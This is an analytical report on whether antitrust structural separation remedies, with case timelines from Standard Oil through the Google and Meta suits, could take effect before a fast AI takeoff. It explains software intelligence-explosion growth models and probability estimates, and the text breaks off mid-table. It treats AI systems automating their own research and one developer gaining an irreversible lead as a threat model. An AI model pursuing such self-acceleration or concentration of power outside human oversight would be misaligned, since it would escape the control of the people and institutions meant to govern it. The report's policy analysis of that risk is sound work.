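# AI takeoff speed and whether market-structure remedies can matter

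## What is being compared: separation remedies and AI takeoff

Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids a company from owning or controlling two specified layers of an industry. Congress, regulators and courts in the United States have imposed it on railroads, banks, television networks and telephone companies. Some legal scholars now want to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few large firms sell computing power to AI developers while building AI models of their own. Takeoff, a term from a separate literature on the future of AI, means the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Nobody knows whether that period would last many years or a few months.

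A court-ordered separation could come too late to matter if AI progress is fast enough. Suppose a government sues a company that runs data centres, asking the court to make it sell a leading AI developer it also owns. The trial, appeals and sale may take years. Suppose also that in the second year of the case, the developer's systems become able to do most of the research that improves AI software. Each improvement then speeds up the search for the next, on chips the company already has, and the developer makes several years' worth of progress before the judge has ruled. Researchers call this kind of rapid, accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion. An order to sell that arrives two years later may change very little. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that decisions would have to be made much faster than human institutions are designed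 to make them, with no time for slow trial and error.

### The AI stack and what a separation does to it

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI stack, meaning the layers needed to build and sell AI, into four: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT, an application, for a joke. ChatGPT uses a model, GPT-4, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Azure runs on processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes.

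Some of these layers have very few firms. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman identifies only one company that makes the lithography machines needed for semiconductors, the Dutch firm ASML, and three that dominate cloud computing (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). He describes the model layer as more competitive, with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic leading, and the application layer as more open still. Separation rules address overlaps like Google's presence in both the cloud and model layers.

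A cloud company that rents computing power to AI developers may also own a developer, which makes its customers its rivals. When chips are scarce, it can serve its own developer first or charge the others more, and it may learn something about their business from what they buy. A regulator could respond with a behavioural remedy, which leaves the ownership alone but orders the company to treat all developers equally, and someone then has to check that it does. A structural remedy makes the company sell the developer to an independent owner, so that it no longer profits from favouring that developer. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001) describes behavioural policies as limiting a firm's ability to shut rivals out, and structural policies as removing its incentive to do so.

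Narechania and Sitaraman point out that even after the sale, a separated platform can still pick and choose its users or charge some of them prohibitive prices, so they would combine separation with rules on equal access. A weaker version, functional separation, lets the parent keep both businesses but requires it to run them as independent affiliates. The legal scholar Lina Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, doubts that this is enough for digital platforms, because it relies on internal barriers to the flow of information. She also cites evidence that antitrust agencies have neglected to monitor conduct remedies. Below, structural separation means full separation, with different owners.

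Proposals for AI differ over which businesses to separate. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options, including barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models (the large general models on which others build applications), making the big technology firms divest their cloud businesses, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it. They would leave chips and cloud together for now because it is still unclear whether that integration brings real benefits.

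Any such rule has to state where one layer ends and the next begins, and companies will dispute the line. Khan expects them to repeat Microsoft's antitrust defence that Windows and its web browser were one integrated product. The court in that case looked at whether consumers wanted a choice of browser. A firm that trains its models on chips of its own design, in its own data centres, could similarly claim that the chips, data centres and models are one integrated product. The OECD adds that the boundary between competitive and non-competitive activities moves over time, and that continually adjusting a separation to follow it would be costly.

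Khan grants that separation also has costs. An integrated firm may avoid charging one markup on top of another, and a platform that cannot enter neighbouring markets may invest less in them. She thinks gains in innovation by outside firms are likely to outweigh these costs. The OECD takes no general position and asks governments to weigh the costs and benefits case by case, so the merits of separation are contested even without considering AI takeoff.

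Separation is one kind of market-structure remedy, meaning any measure that changes who owns the firms in a market or who can enter it. Others include blocking a merger and compelling a firm to give rivals access to its facilities. Much of the reasoning below about timing also applies to them.

### Two legal routes to the same sale

A court can order a separation after a company has broken the law. Under American antitrust law, the government or a private party must first prove anticompetitive conduct and its effects, and the judge must then fit the remedy to the harm. Khan expects this route to cost more and take significantly longer than legislation or rulemaking. She also thinks it is harder to win, because the courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by internet providers that they could not compete because AT&T sold them wholesale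 access at high prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court reasoned that AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market at all. A developer that objected to its cloud supplier's prices would have to get around that ruling. A victory would bind only the defendant. Narechania and Sitaraman note that enforcers must bring a separate case against each offender, and that consolidation can continue, potentially for years, before a court redresses it.

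The alternative is an ex ante rule, which applies in advance and doesn't require proof that a company broke the law. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of the Hepburn Act of 1906, in which Congress barred railroads from carrying commodities, with one exception, from any company in which they held a stake. Nobody had to show that a railroad had mistreated a shipper. For AI, Congress could write the separation into a statute, or state the principle and leave the design to an agency. Khan argues, relying on a 1973 appeals court decision, that the Federal Trade Commission could act without new legislation by making a rule under its existing power over unfair methods of competition.

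A legislature that requires separation in advance can choose when to begin, because it doesn't have to wait for a violation, and its rule reaches every firm in the layer at once. But a bill has to pass, an agency may have to write detailed rules, and the companies then have to find buyers, so a contentious statute could easily take longer than a lawsuit.

Khan quotes Judge Richard Posner on "the tension between law time and new-economy real time", and recommends that any new separation be reviewed every two or three years to make sure it still suits the market. That interval seems sensible for ordinary technology markets, but a one-year takeoff could start and finish between two reviews.

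Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI moves too fast for regulation. They argue that although the models change constantly, the layers and the economics that concentrate them are fairly stable, so lawmakers can already see where the harms will arise. They add that waiting gives firms time to entrench themselves and grow strong enough to block a rule. This is a persuasive argument that a legislature knows enough to act, but it doesn't establish that a rule would take effect in time. If anything, their warning that some consolidation "cannot effectively be undone later" makes the timing more pressing.

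### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Writers on takeoff have used "slow" and "fast" to mean quite different things, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days.

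*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026), a catalogue of the field's terms, reproduces an economic test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. In another of the catalogue's entries, from 2008, the economist Robin Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years, which makes Christiano's slow takeoff nearly four times as fast as normal growth. The economist William Nordhaus set his threshold for an economic "singularity" at growth of 20 percent a year, just above the rate in Christiano's slow case.

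Takeoff speed measured in clock time can also differ from takeoff speed measured by economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, notes that capabilities could rise rapidly inside laboratories before companies deploy them. Output would then grow as usual during the takeoff. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until just before transforming it. Output would then jump, and the gradual technical development would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test.

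More recent writing tends to compare AI progress with its earlier pace. Cunningham quotes Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 described a software intelligence explosion as "multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year" through software advances alone. In the rapid position, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, a feedback loop compresses years of capability progress into months or weeks.

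This reference follows that usage. A fast takeoff compresses several years of AI progress into a year or less, where a "year of progress" means what developers achieved in a year before the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts several years or more. Takeoffs of intermediate length, such as eighteen months, are hard to classify. On the scale in Bostrom's book, takeoffs of six months and six years are both "moderate", so the contrast that matters for competition law lies mostly within that middle category.

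This report measures capability rather than output because a developer gets ahead of its rivals in the laboratory first, and the change may show up late in economic statistics. The drawback is that a regulator might not know a fast takeoff had begun. Governments publish output figures, but much of the best evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research is proprietary to the companies doing it, as Sarma and colleagues note.

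### Speed, start date and the time left for law

A takeoff's speed and its start date are separate matters, though people who expect AI to arrive soon often also expect it to accelerate sharply. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the distinction with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI arrives very early. They say even that forecast may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, since reaching human-level AI soon does not imply a sudden jump afterwards. For lawmakers, the start date can matter more than the speed, because a fast takeoff that begins in fifteen years leaves them more time to act than a slow one that begins tomorrow.

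A simple comparison brings these times together. It is this reference's own framing and does not come from the legal or the AI literature. A remedy can bear on the outcome only if

R < H + W

R is the remedy lag, the time from the start of legal action to a real change in the market. It starts when a plaintiff files a lawsuit or a legislator introduces a bill, and it continues past the judgment or vote until the market changes. In the cloud example, it ends when the developer has a new owner and the cloud company no longer has a reason to favour it. Some effects may come sooner. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's view that big antitrust cases have shaped markets by deterring bad behaviour. If a pending suit changes how companies deal with their rivals, R is shorter than the time the case takes in court.

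H is the head start, the time from the start of legal action to the start of the takeoff. It depends on both AI and politics. If the takeoff begins on a given date whatever lawmakers do, each year they delay shortens H by a year and leaves R unchanged.

W is the window, the time from the start of the takeoff until one developer's lead over the others, in months or in capability, can no longer be reversed. W might be shorter than the takeoff, if a lead becomes irreversible halfway through, or longer, if a developer finishes well ahead but still depends for years on chips, customers and permissions that other people control. W is probably the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because a lead may become irreversible without anyone noticing.

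A remedy must meet the condition to matter, but meeting it is not enough. A separation could take effect with years to spare and still fail if the leading developer bought the same computing power from its former parent under contract.

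## How long a structural remedy takes to change a market

American courts have rarely broken up a dominant company. In the two best-known cases, Standard Oil and AT&T, separation came five and nine years after the government sued. No later suit seeking a breakup has produced one. These cases are the best guide to the remedy lag, R, although there are few of them and none involved an AI developer.

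A monopolization case, in which the government accuses a company of gaining or keeping a monopoly illegally, begins with an investigation and a complaint. A trial follows, then a ruling on liability (whether the company broke the law), a ruling on the remedy, an appeal and a period of implementation. Customers and rivals then need time to respond. *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department's case about Google's search engine, is now six years old, and its appeal and implementation are happening at the same time.

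### From investigation to remedy ruling

The Justice Department announced a review of the large online platforms in July 2019 and sued Google fifteen months later. Investigators need this time to collect internal documents and talk to customers and rivals, because the complaint has to define a market and explain how the company closed it to competition. R does not include the investigation, so a government that has not started one may have to add a year or more.

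Judge Amit Mehta recounts the history of the case against Google in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The Justice Department and 11 states sued on 20 October 2020, and 38 more states and territories brought a similar suit two months later. They accused Google of protecting its monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. The trial opened on 12 September 2023, almost three years after the first complaint. Before it, the parties went through a long period of discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other, and Google then filed motions to dispose of claims without a trial. Mehta granted some of these motions, which narrowed the dispute.

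Testimony ended on 16 November 2023, but Mehta did not rule until 5 August 2024. He had thousands of pages of exhibits to review, and the parties filed further briefs and came back for two days of closing arguments. He also had to decide, in order, which markets existed, whether Google had monopoly power in them, whether its contracts harmed competition, and whether any benefits justified them. He concluded that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertising that appears with search results.

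The parties had asked Judge Mehta to deal with liability and remedy separately, so work on the remedy began only in September 2024. That work took about six more months of discovery and a three-week hearing, with evidence from nearly 50 witnesses. Mehta issued a 230-page opinion on 2 September 2025, thirteen months after finding Google liable.

The Microsoft case, which produced the one quick breakup order of modern times, helps explain why a judge would take so long over this stage. In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, only two months after ruling that it had broken the law. An appeals court threw out the order a year later, partly because he had held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy, and told trial judges to explain how a remedy would achieve its purpose. Mehta cites that instruction in his own work, although a court can move faster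 than he did.

### Why two judges refused a breakup

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser, which uses Google as the default search engine and accounts for about 20 percent of searches in the United States. Mehta rejected the sale in his September opinion. Under the Microsoft precedent, a structural remedy requires clearer evidence than usual that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Mehta thought Google's contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine and its record of innovation. He also thought the sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome relies on Google's systems for sign-in, data storage and security. Even the plaintiffs' economist expected the sale to shift only about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

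He distinguished an older case in which the Supreme Court made the chemical company du Pont sell its shares in General Motors. Courts order sales more readily when an illegal acquisition created the problem, because a sale undoes it. A cloud company's stake in an outside AI developer looks more like du Pont's shareholding, while a developer built in-house on the parent company's chips and data centres looks more like Chrome. An order to separate an in-house developer would probably be harder to win in court and would take longer to carry out.

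Acquisitions do not guarantee a breakup, however. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the tools through which websites sell advertising space. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, its advertising exchange. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* traces both products at issue to acquisitions, but Brinkema did not find the purchases themselves anticompetitive. In September 2026 she refused to order the sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed", and ordered changes to Google's conduct instead. That decision came about a year after the remedies trial ended, according to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*.

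Delay was one of the practical objections to a sale. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that Brinkema worried during the trial that there was no credible buyer, since an obvious candidate like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. She also pointed out that the market was changing too fast to predict what it would look like in three to five years. A sale is hard to reverse, so a court would almost certainly suspend the order until Google had finished appealing, possibly for years. Rules on conduct could start to have an effect within a year.

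Because a breakup takes a long time, a judge has a reason not to order one, and that reason gets stronger as the market changes faster. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to break up AI companies through the courts.

### How AI changed the search case

The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, a commentary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) as virtually absent from the market that year. At the trial in late 2023, no witness called it a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in April 2025, the first witness testified mainly about generative AI. ChatGPT had passed 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, and an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the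 first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

Mehta responded by extending the remedy to AI products. Google cannot buy exclusive placement for its chatbot, Gemini, as it had for its search engine. He wanted to stop Google from carrying its dominance into the new market, even though the original complaint did not involve that market.

AI also made him more cautious. The plaintiffs had asked for a ban on nearly all of Google's payments for search placement, which exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Mehta agreed a ban could open up the market, but he feared it would hurt companies that depend on the money, such as Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which warned it might go out of business. He also thought the payments were easier to accept now that AI companies were attracting hundreds of billions of dollars. In his view, these companies were better placed to compete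 with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He left open a later ban if competition did not return.

Mehta's own findings supply part of a good reply to this. Google was still dominant in 2025. No rival had taken market share from it, and no new competitor had entered. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, but had not persuaded any new distributor to make it the default. Google's AI-written summaries had, if anything, strengthened its position, since searches in the United States rose by 1.5 to 2 percent after their introduction.

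Later events have also favoured Google. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, notes that Apple agreed to build Gemini into its voice assistant, Siri, shortly after the final judgment. He doubts that independent AI developers will do much to erode Google's market power without further intervention, because Google remains the default on both major types of smartphone and has an unequalled index of the web. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's searches were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years and its search revenue was up 12 percent. These figures don't measure Google's market share, and chatbots may be growing faster. Google also earns less from its AI-driven searches than from ordinary ones. Still, there is little evidence so far that AI will solve the monopoly problem before the court does.

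Critics on both sides have drawn lessons from the timing. *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, takes it as evidence that antitrust is limited in markets driven by rapid innovation. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges found Google's conduct illegal but let it keep its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Whoever is right about the remedy, an important new technology went from launch to mass use between the complaint and the order, even though AI was not yet improving itself at anything like the speed of a fast takeoff.

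### Appeal and implementation

Mehta gave the parties eight days from his September 2025 opinion to present a joint final judgment, the document that binds Google. They could not agree on one, and he issued it on 5 December, three months after the opinion. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of that date explains how he settled the disputes, including one over the meaning of "GenAI Product". The plaintiffs' wording covered anything that used generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google's might have excluded anything other than a mobile app. Mehta limited the term to products that have answering questions across a wide range of topics as one of their principal functions. A court that separated cloud computing from AI models could expect a similar dispute over the word "model".

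The judgment runs for six years. It limits default contracts to one year, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported, and it requires Google to share some of its search data with rivals. Google must also syndicate its search results, licensing them to rivals that can't yet produce good results of their own. To qualify for this help, rivals must meet security standards and show that they plan to compete, and they must requalify every year. The plaintiffs objected that the annual check was red tape that would delay competition.

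Google filed its appeal on 16 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit usually takes about a year to decide after a notice of appeal. The search appeal is taking longer. The enforcers are appealing too, and the reported dispute is about payments, not Chrome. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that they asked the court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Dreid's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (2026) reported the states' argument that Google can otherwise use its past illegal gains to buy future defaults.

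Written arguments were due to continue until the end of October 2026. Early that month, both sides asked the court to give the case priority and hear it as soon as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The court instead scheduled the hearing for January 2027, as Perlman (2026) reported on 23 November in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*. The judges will then need time to write a decision, and the losing side can ask the Supreme Court to review it.

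Implementation has been slow even though no court has suspended it. In May 2026, Mehta refused Google's request to pause the data-sharing order during the appeal because any sharing was still months away. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that two seats were empty on the technical committee meant to oversee the work. The plaintiffs thought sharing might be possible in the autumn or winter, but Mehta called that estimate "rosy" because Google still had to negotiate licences and rivals had to qualify. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October, Google accused the enforcers of demanding measures that went beyond the court's order.

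At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after the final judgment, Mehta said he was concerned that preparation of the data-sharing and syndication remedies was still dragging on (Koenig 2026). On 16 November, the technical committee told him that Google could share its search results with AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of search results to support a chatbot's answers (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). More than six years after the complaint, the committee was still advising the judge on whether one of the main remedies was feasible.

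Other parts of the remedy were quicker. Google told Mehta during the remedies phase in 2025 that it had already removed the exclusionary terms from its existing contracts. A simple prohibition needs no technical committee, and a company that expects to lose may comply early. This fits Tim Wu's view that big antitrust cases can change behaviour before they end, although Google made the change more than four years after the complaint and kept the payments in place.

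### Seven cases compared

The table compares the search case with six other government suits that sought to break up a large company. They are the most famous examples, not a random sample.

| Case | Complaint | Outcome so far | Time from complaint | Separation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld the breakup in May 1911; company carried it out by December | 5 years | Yes |
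| IBM | January 1969 | Justice Department dropped the case in January 1982 | 13 years | No |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Settlement in January 1982; divestiture in January 1984 | 9 years | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Breakup order in June 2000; reversal in June 2001 | 3 years to reversal | No |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | Judge refused a breakup in September 2025; appeals pending | Nearly 5 years to refusal | No |
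| Meta | December 2020 | Judge ruled for Meta in November 2025; appeal pending | Nearly 5 years to ruling | No |
| Google (ad tech) | January 2023 | Judge refused a breakup in September 2026; Google plans to appeal | Over 3½ years to refusal | No |

Two of the seven ended in separation, the more recent in 1984. AT&T agreed to that breakup about a year into its trial, which spared the government a contested ruling and a long appeal on the merits. The settlement still took two years to carry out, even with AT&T's cooperation. The company had to divide staff, equipment and debts between itself and seven new regional companies.

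IBM's case shows that a determined defence can hold off a structural remedy while the market changes. The trial began in 1975, and the Justice Department abandoned the case before the judge had ruled. By then, IBM had introduced its own personal computer, and the industry was very different from the one described in the complaint.

Changes in the market can also decide a case. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had to prove that Meta was still a monopolist at the time of the trial. The rise of TikTok made that much harder, and Meta won. An AI developer could use the same defence if the lead changed hands a few times while the case was in court, even if one developer's lead was about to become permanent.

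Courts sometimes try conduct rules first and consider separation later, which makes the process longer. Mehta cites the Supreme Court's 1968 United Shoe Machinery decision, in which the Court told the trial judge to consider stronger measures because the original order had not restored competition after ten years. The plaintiffs in the search case proposed a similar sequence, in which Google might have to sell Android, its mobile operating system, if competition had not increased substantially within five years of the judgment. Mehta rejected this proposal, under which the sale could not have begun until late 2030, ten years after the complaint.

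### After the separation

A breakup changes the companies' ownership on a single day, but competition may take much longer to develop. Standard Oil gave its stockholders shares in its successors in proportion to their holdings. The same people owned all the new companies at first, so those companies had little reason to compete hard with one another.

AT&T's breakup gives a clearer measure of how long a remedy takes. It separated the long-distance business from the local telephone companies, which had controlled the connection to each customer and had reason to favour their parent. According to the Federal Communications Commission, AT&T had about 90 percent of long-distance revenue in 1984, the year of the breakup. Its share fell to about 65 percent by 1990, six years later, and to a little over half by 1995, after eleven years.

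The breakup was only part of the reason for this decline. Regulators and courts had begun to open long-distance service to competitors in the 1970s. The settlement also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier an equal connection, and they did most of this work between 1984 and 1986. Until the work was finished in an area, customers there often had to dial extra digits to use one of AT&T's rivals.

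AI markets might adjust faster. Many customers can switch models in an afternoon, and ChatGPT reached 100 million daily users in about two years. But an independent AI developer short of computing power would still have to sign contracts with the newly separated cloud company, wait for capacity and train a better model. If chips were scarce, the change of ownership would not increase the supply.

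### A range for R

For a contested American case that ends in separation, a defensible range for R is five to ten years from the complaint to new ownership. Standard Oil is at the bottom of the range and AT&T is near the top. The three recent cases are consistent with this range, although none has led to a breakup. The quickest, the ad tech case, took more than three and a half years to reach a remedy ruling. If Brinkema had ordered a sale, Google's appeal would probably have taken at least a year, and finding a buyer and transferring the business could easily have taken another, bringing the total to more than five and a half years.

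A breakup within four years of the complaint is conceivable. Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft's breakup 25 months after the complaint, and the appeal took another year. If the order had survived, Microsoft might have split in 2002. But the order failed partly because Jackson rushed the remedy, so four years is better treated as a best case than as the low end of the normal range. Injunctions, merger review and ex ante rules might work sooner, and a company might settle early.

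How much time to add for the market's response depends on the remedy's aim. If the aim is only to end a cloud company's conflict of interest, the sale does that at once, so R stays at five to ten years. If the aim is for rival developers to become strong competitors, the AT&T record suggests adding roughly two to six years. The local companies took two years to provide most of the equal connections, and AT&T took six to lose a quarter of the market. This part of the estimate is much less certain than the rest, because one telephone company's history is thin evidence for AI.

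The range also assumes that the government wins a separation. If it sued in January 2027 and won, the companies would have separate owners between 2032 and 2037.

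## How fast AI progress could become if AI does the research

Whether a breakup that takes five to ten years can come in time depends partly on how much AI progress would speed up once AI did the research. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate this speed-up, mostly with the same simple model of research. Their estimates range from a short-lived speed-up to ten years of progress in one year, depending on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

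### The software feedback loop

AI developers improve their systems with more chips and with better software, which here includes training algorithms, data and techniques for getting more out of a finished model. New chip factories take years to build, but developers can use better software almost immediately on the chips they already have, so most research on fast takeoff focuses on software.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic feedback loop in 1965. In a modern version, a developer has an AI system that can do everything its human researchers do. Many copies of the system propose changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and keep what works. If one change halves the computing power each copy uses, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. A change that made each copy smarter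 or quicker would have a similar effect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ now, once AI reaches expert level with each copy using as much computing power as today.

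Two things hold the loop back. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and they find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into a model of technological progress in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how others have adapted it to AI. In its simplest form, the growth law is

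growth rate of software = c × (research labour)^λ × (software level)^(−β)

The software level is how much useful AI work a given stock of chips can do, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.6, only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same staff progresses about 30 percent more slowly each time the software level doubles.

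The ratio λ/β is called the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

Human research labour grows only as fast as a developer can hire. On a fixed stock of chips, AI research labour grows in proportion to the software level, so the growth rate in the formula becomes proportional to (software level)^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, r exceeds 1 and progress accelerates, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If r is exactly 1, the software level doubles at regular intervals, and if r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

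### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose r = 1.2, λ = 1, and the first doubling of software takes one month. Then β is about 0.83, and each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. The second takes 27 days and the tenth about 11. The first ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold and take roughly 6.3 months in total. Because the intervals keep shrinking by the same ratio, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 9.2 months. At that point, the formula gives an infinite level of software.

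With r = 0.8 and everything else the same, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. The tenth takes nearly five months, and the thousandfold gain takes a little over two years. Both values of r are within the range of existing evidence. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates from 0.8 to 3.5 for different areas of AI.

Real software has limits, so nobody expects growth to actually become infinite. Ord adds a more practical objection. Growth can diverge only if the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. In the example, the thirty-first doubling would take less than a day, but a developer now needs about three months to train a new leading model. If the generation time has a floor, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite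 time, however large each generation's gains are.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a different model. He measures how much further improvement each improvement produces by the next development cycle, much as epidemiologists count the new infections each case causes. If that number is two, the effect of an improvement can double at most once per cycle, however much research a developer fits into it.

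Developers can shorten the cycle by continuing to improve one model through post-training, the additional training that follows the main run and takes much less time. They can also use some of their efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. A thousandfold gain in 6.3 months would depend heavily on these methods, because that is only enough time for two training runs of the current length.

### From the formula to probabilities

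The most detailed attempt to attach probabilities to such a surge is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start the clock when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the developer gets no more chips after that and never pauses for safety checks or legal advice. They then run a version of the growth law many times, each time picking values at random from these ranges:

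| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The third quantity corresponds to λ in the worked example. Its median is 0.3 instead of 1 because the two researchers allow for crowding and treat labour as only half of what research needs, the other half being computing power for experiments. Progress therefore accelerates much more slowly. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the last. The researchers also lower r as software approaches its limits, so in the median case progress speeds up for a while and then slows down.

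They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that the surge would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20 percent that it would compress ten or more years into that time. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40 percent. These years of progress include gains from both chips and software. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated that version from o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

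Most of the surge in the median case comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. At eight times the usual pace, that takes nine months without further acceleration. With their median values for the other parameters, it still takes seven or eight months. If r stayed at 0.8, it would take about seventeen months. Progress can therefore become very fast for a time even if r does not exceed 1, although ten years of progress in one year would usually need a long period of acceleration.

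The evidence for an eightfold speed-up is thin. One source is a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Other methods gave speed-ups in software progress of 10 to 28 times. The two researchers chose a lower figure to be cautious, which was reasonable because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before AI can replace every researcher.

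Their estimate of r involves even more judgement. They begin with a study of image-recognition software by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which found that efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and to 4 to include post-training. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to design for, and to 1.2 because researchers will have used up the easy ideas by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but several are close to guesses. Without the first adjustment, for capability, the estimate would end up well below 1.

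The probability that progress accelerates at all, also about 60 percent, follows from the range Davidson and Houlden chose for r. The range runs from a third of the median to three times it, and on a logarithmic scale 58 percent of that range lies above 1. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that its exact numbers "are obviously not to be trusted".

In one variation, allowing for the time it takes to retrain models hardly changed the results. Another started the simulation earlier, with AI taking over research gradually. This left the chance of three years of progress in one year at just under 60 percent but raised the chance of ten years in one from 18 to 32 percent, partly because this variation used more favourable values. The three-year result changed less than the ten-year one, but both variations share most of the original's assumptions.

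### The slower loops through chips

If software alone cannot sustain the acceleration, AI could still speed up its own development by improving the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI does the work of AI researchers. In the chip technology loop, AI also does the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. The table gives their rough estimates for each loop on its own.

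| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model; less for post-training | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
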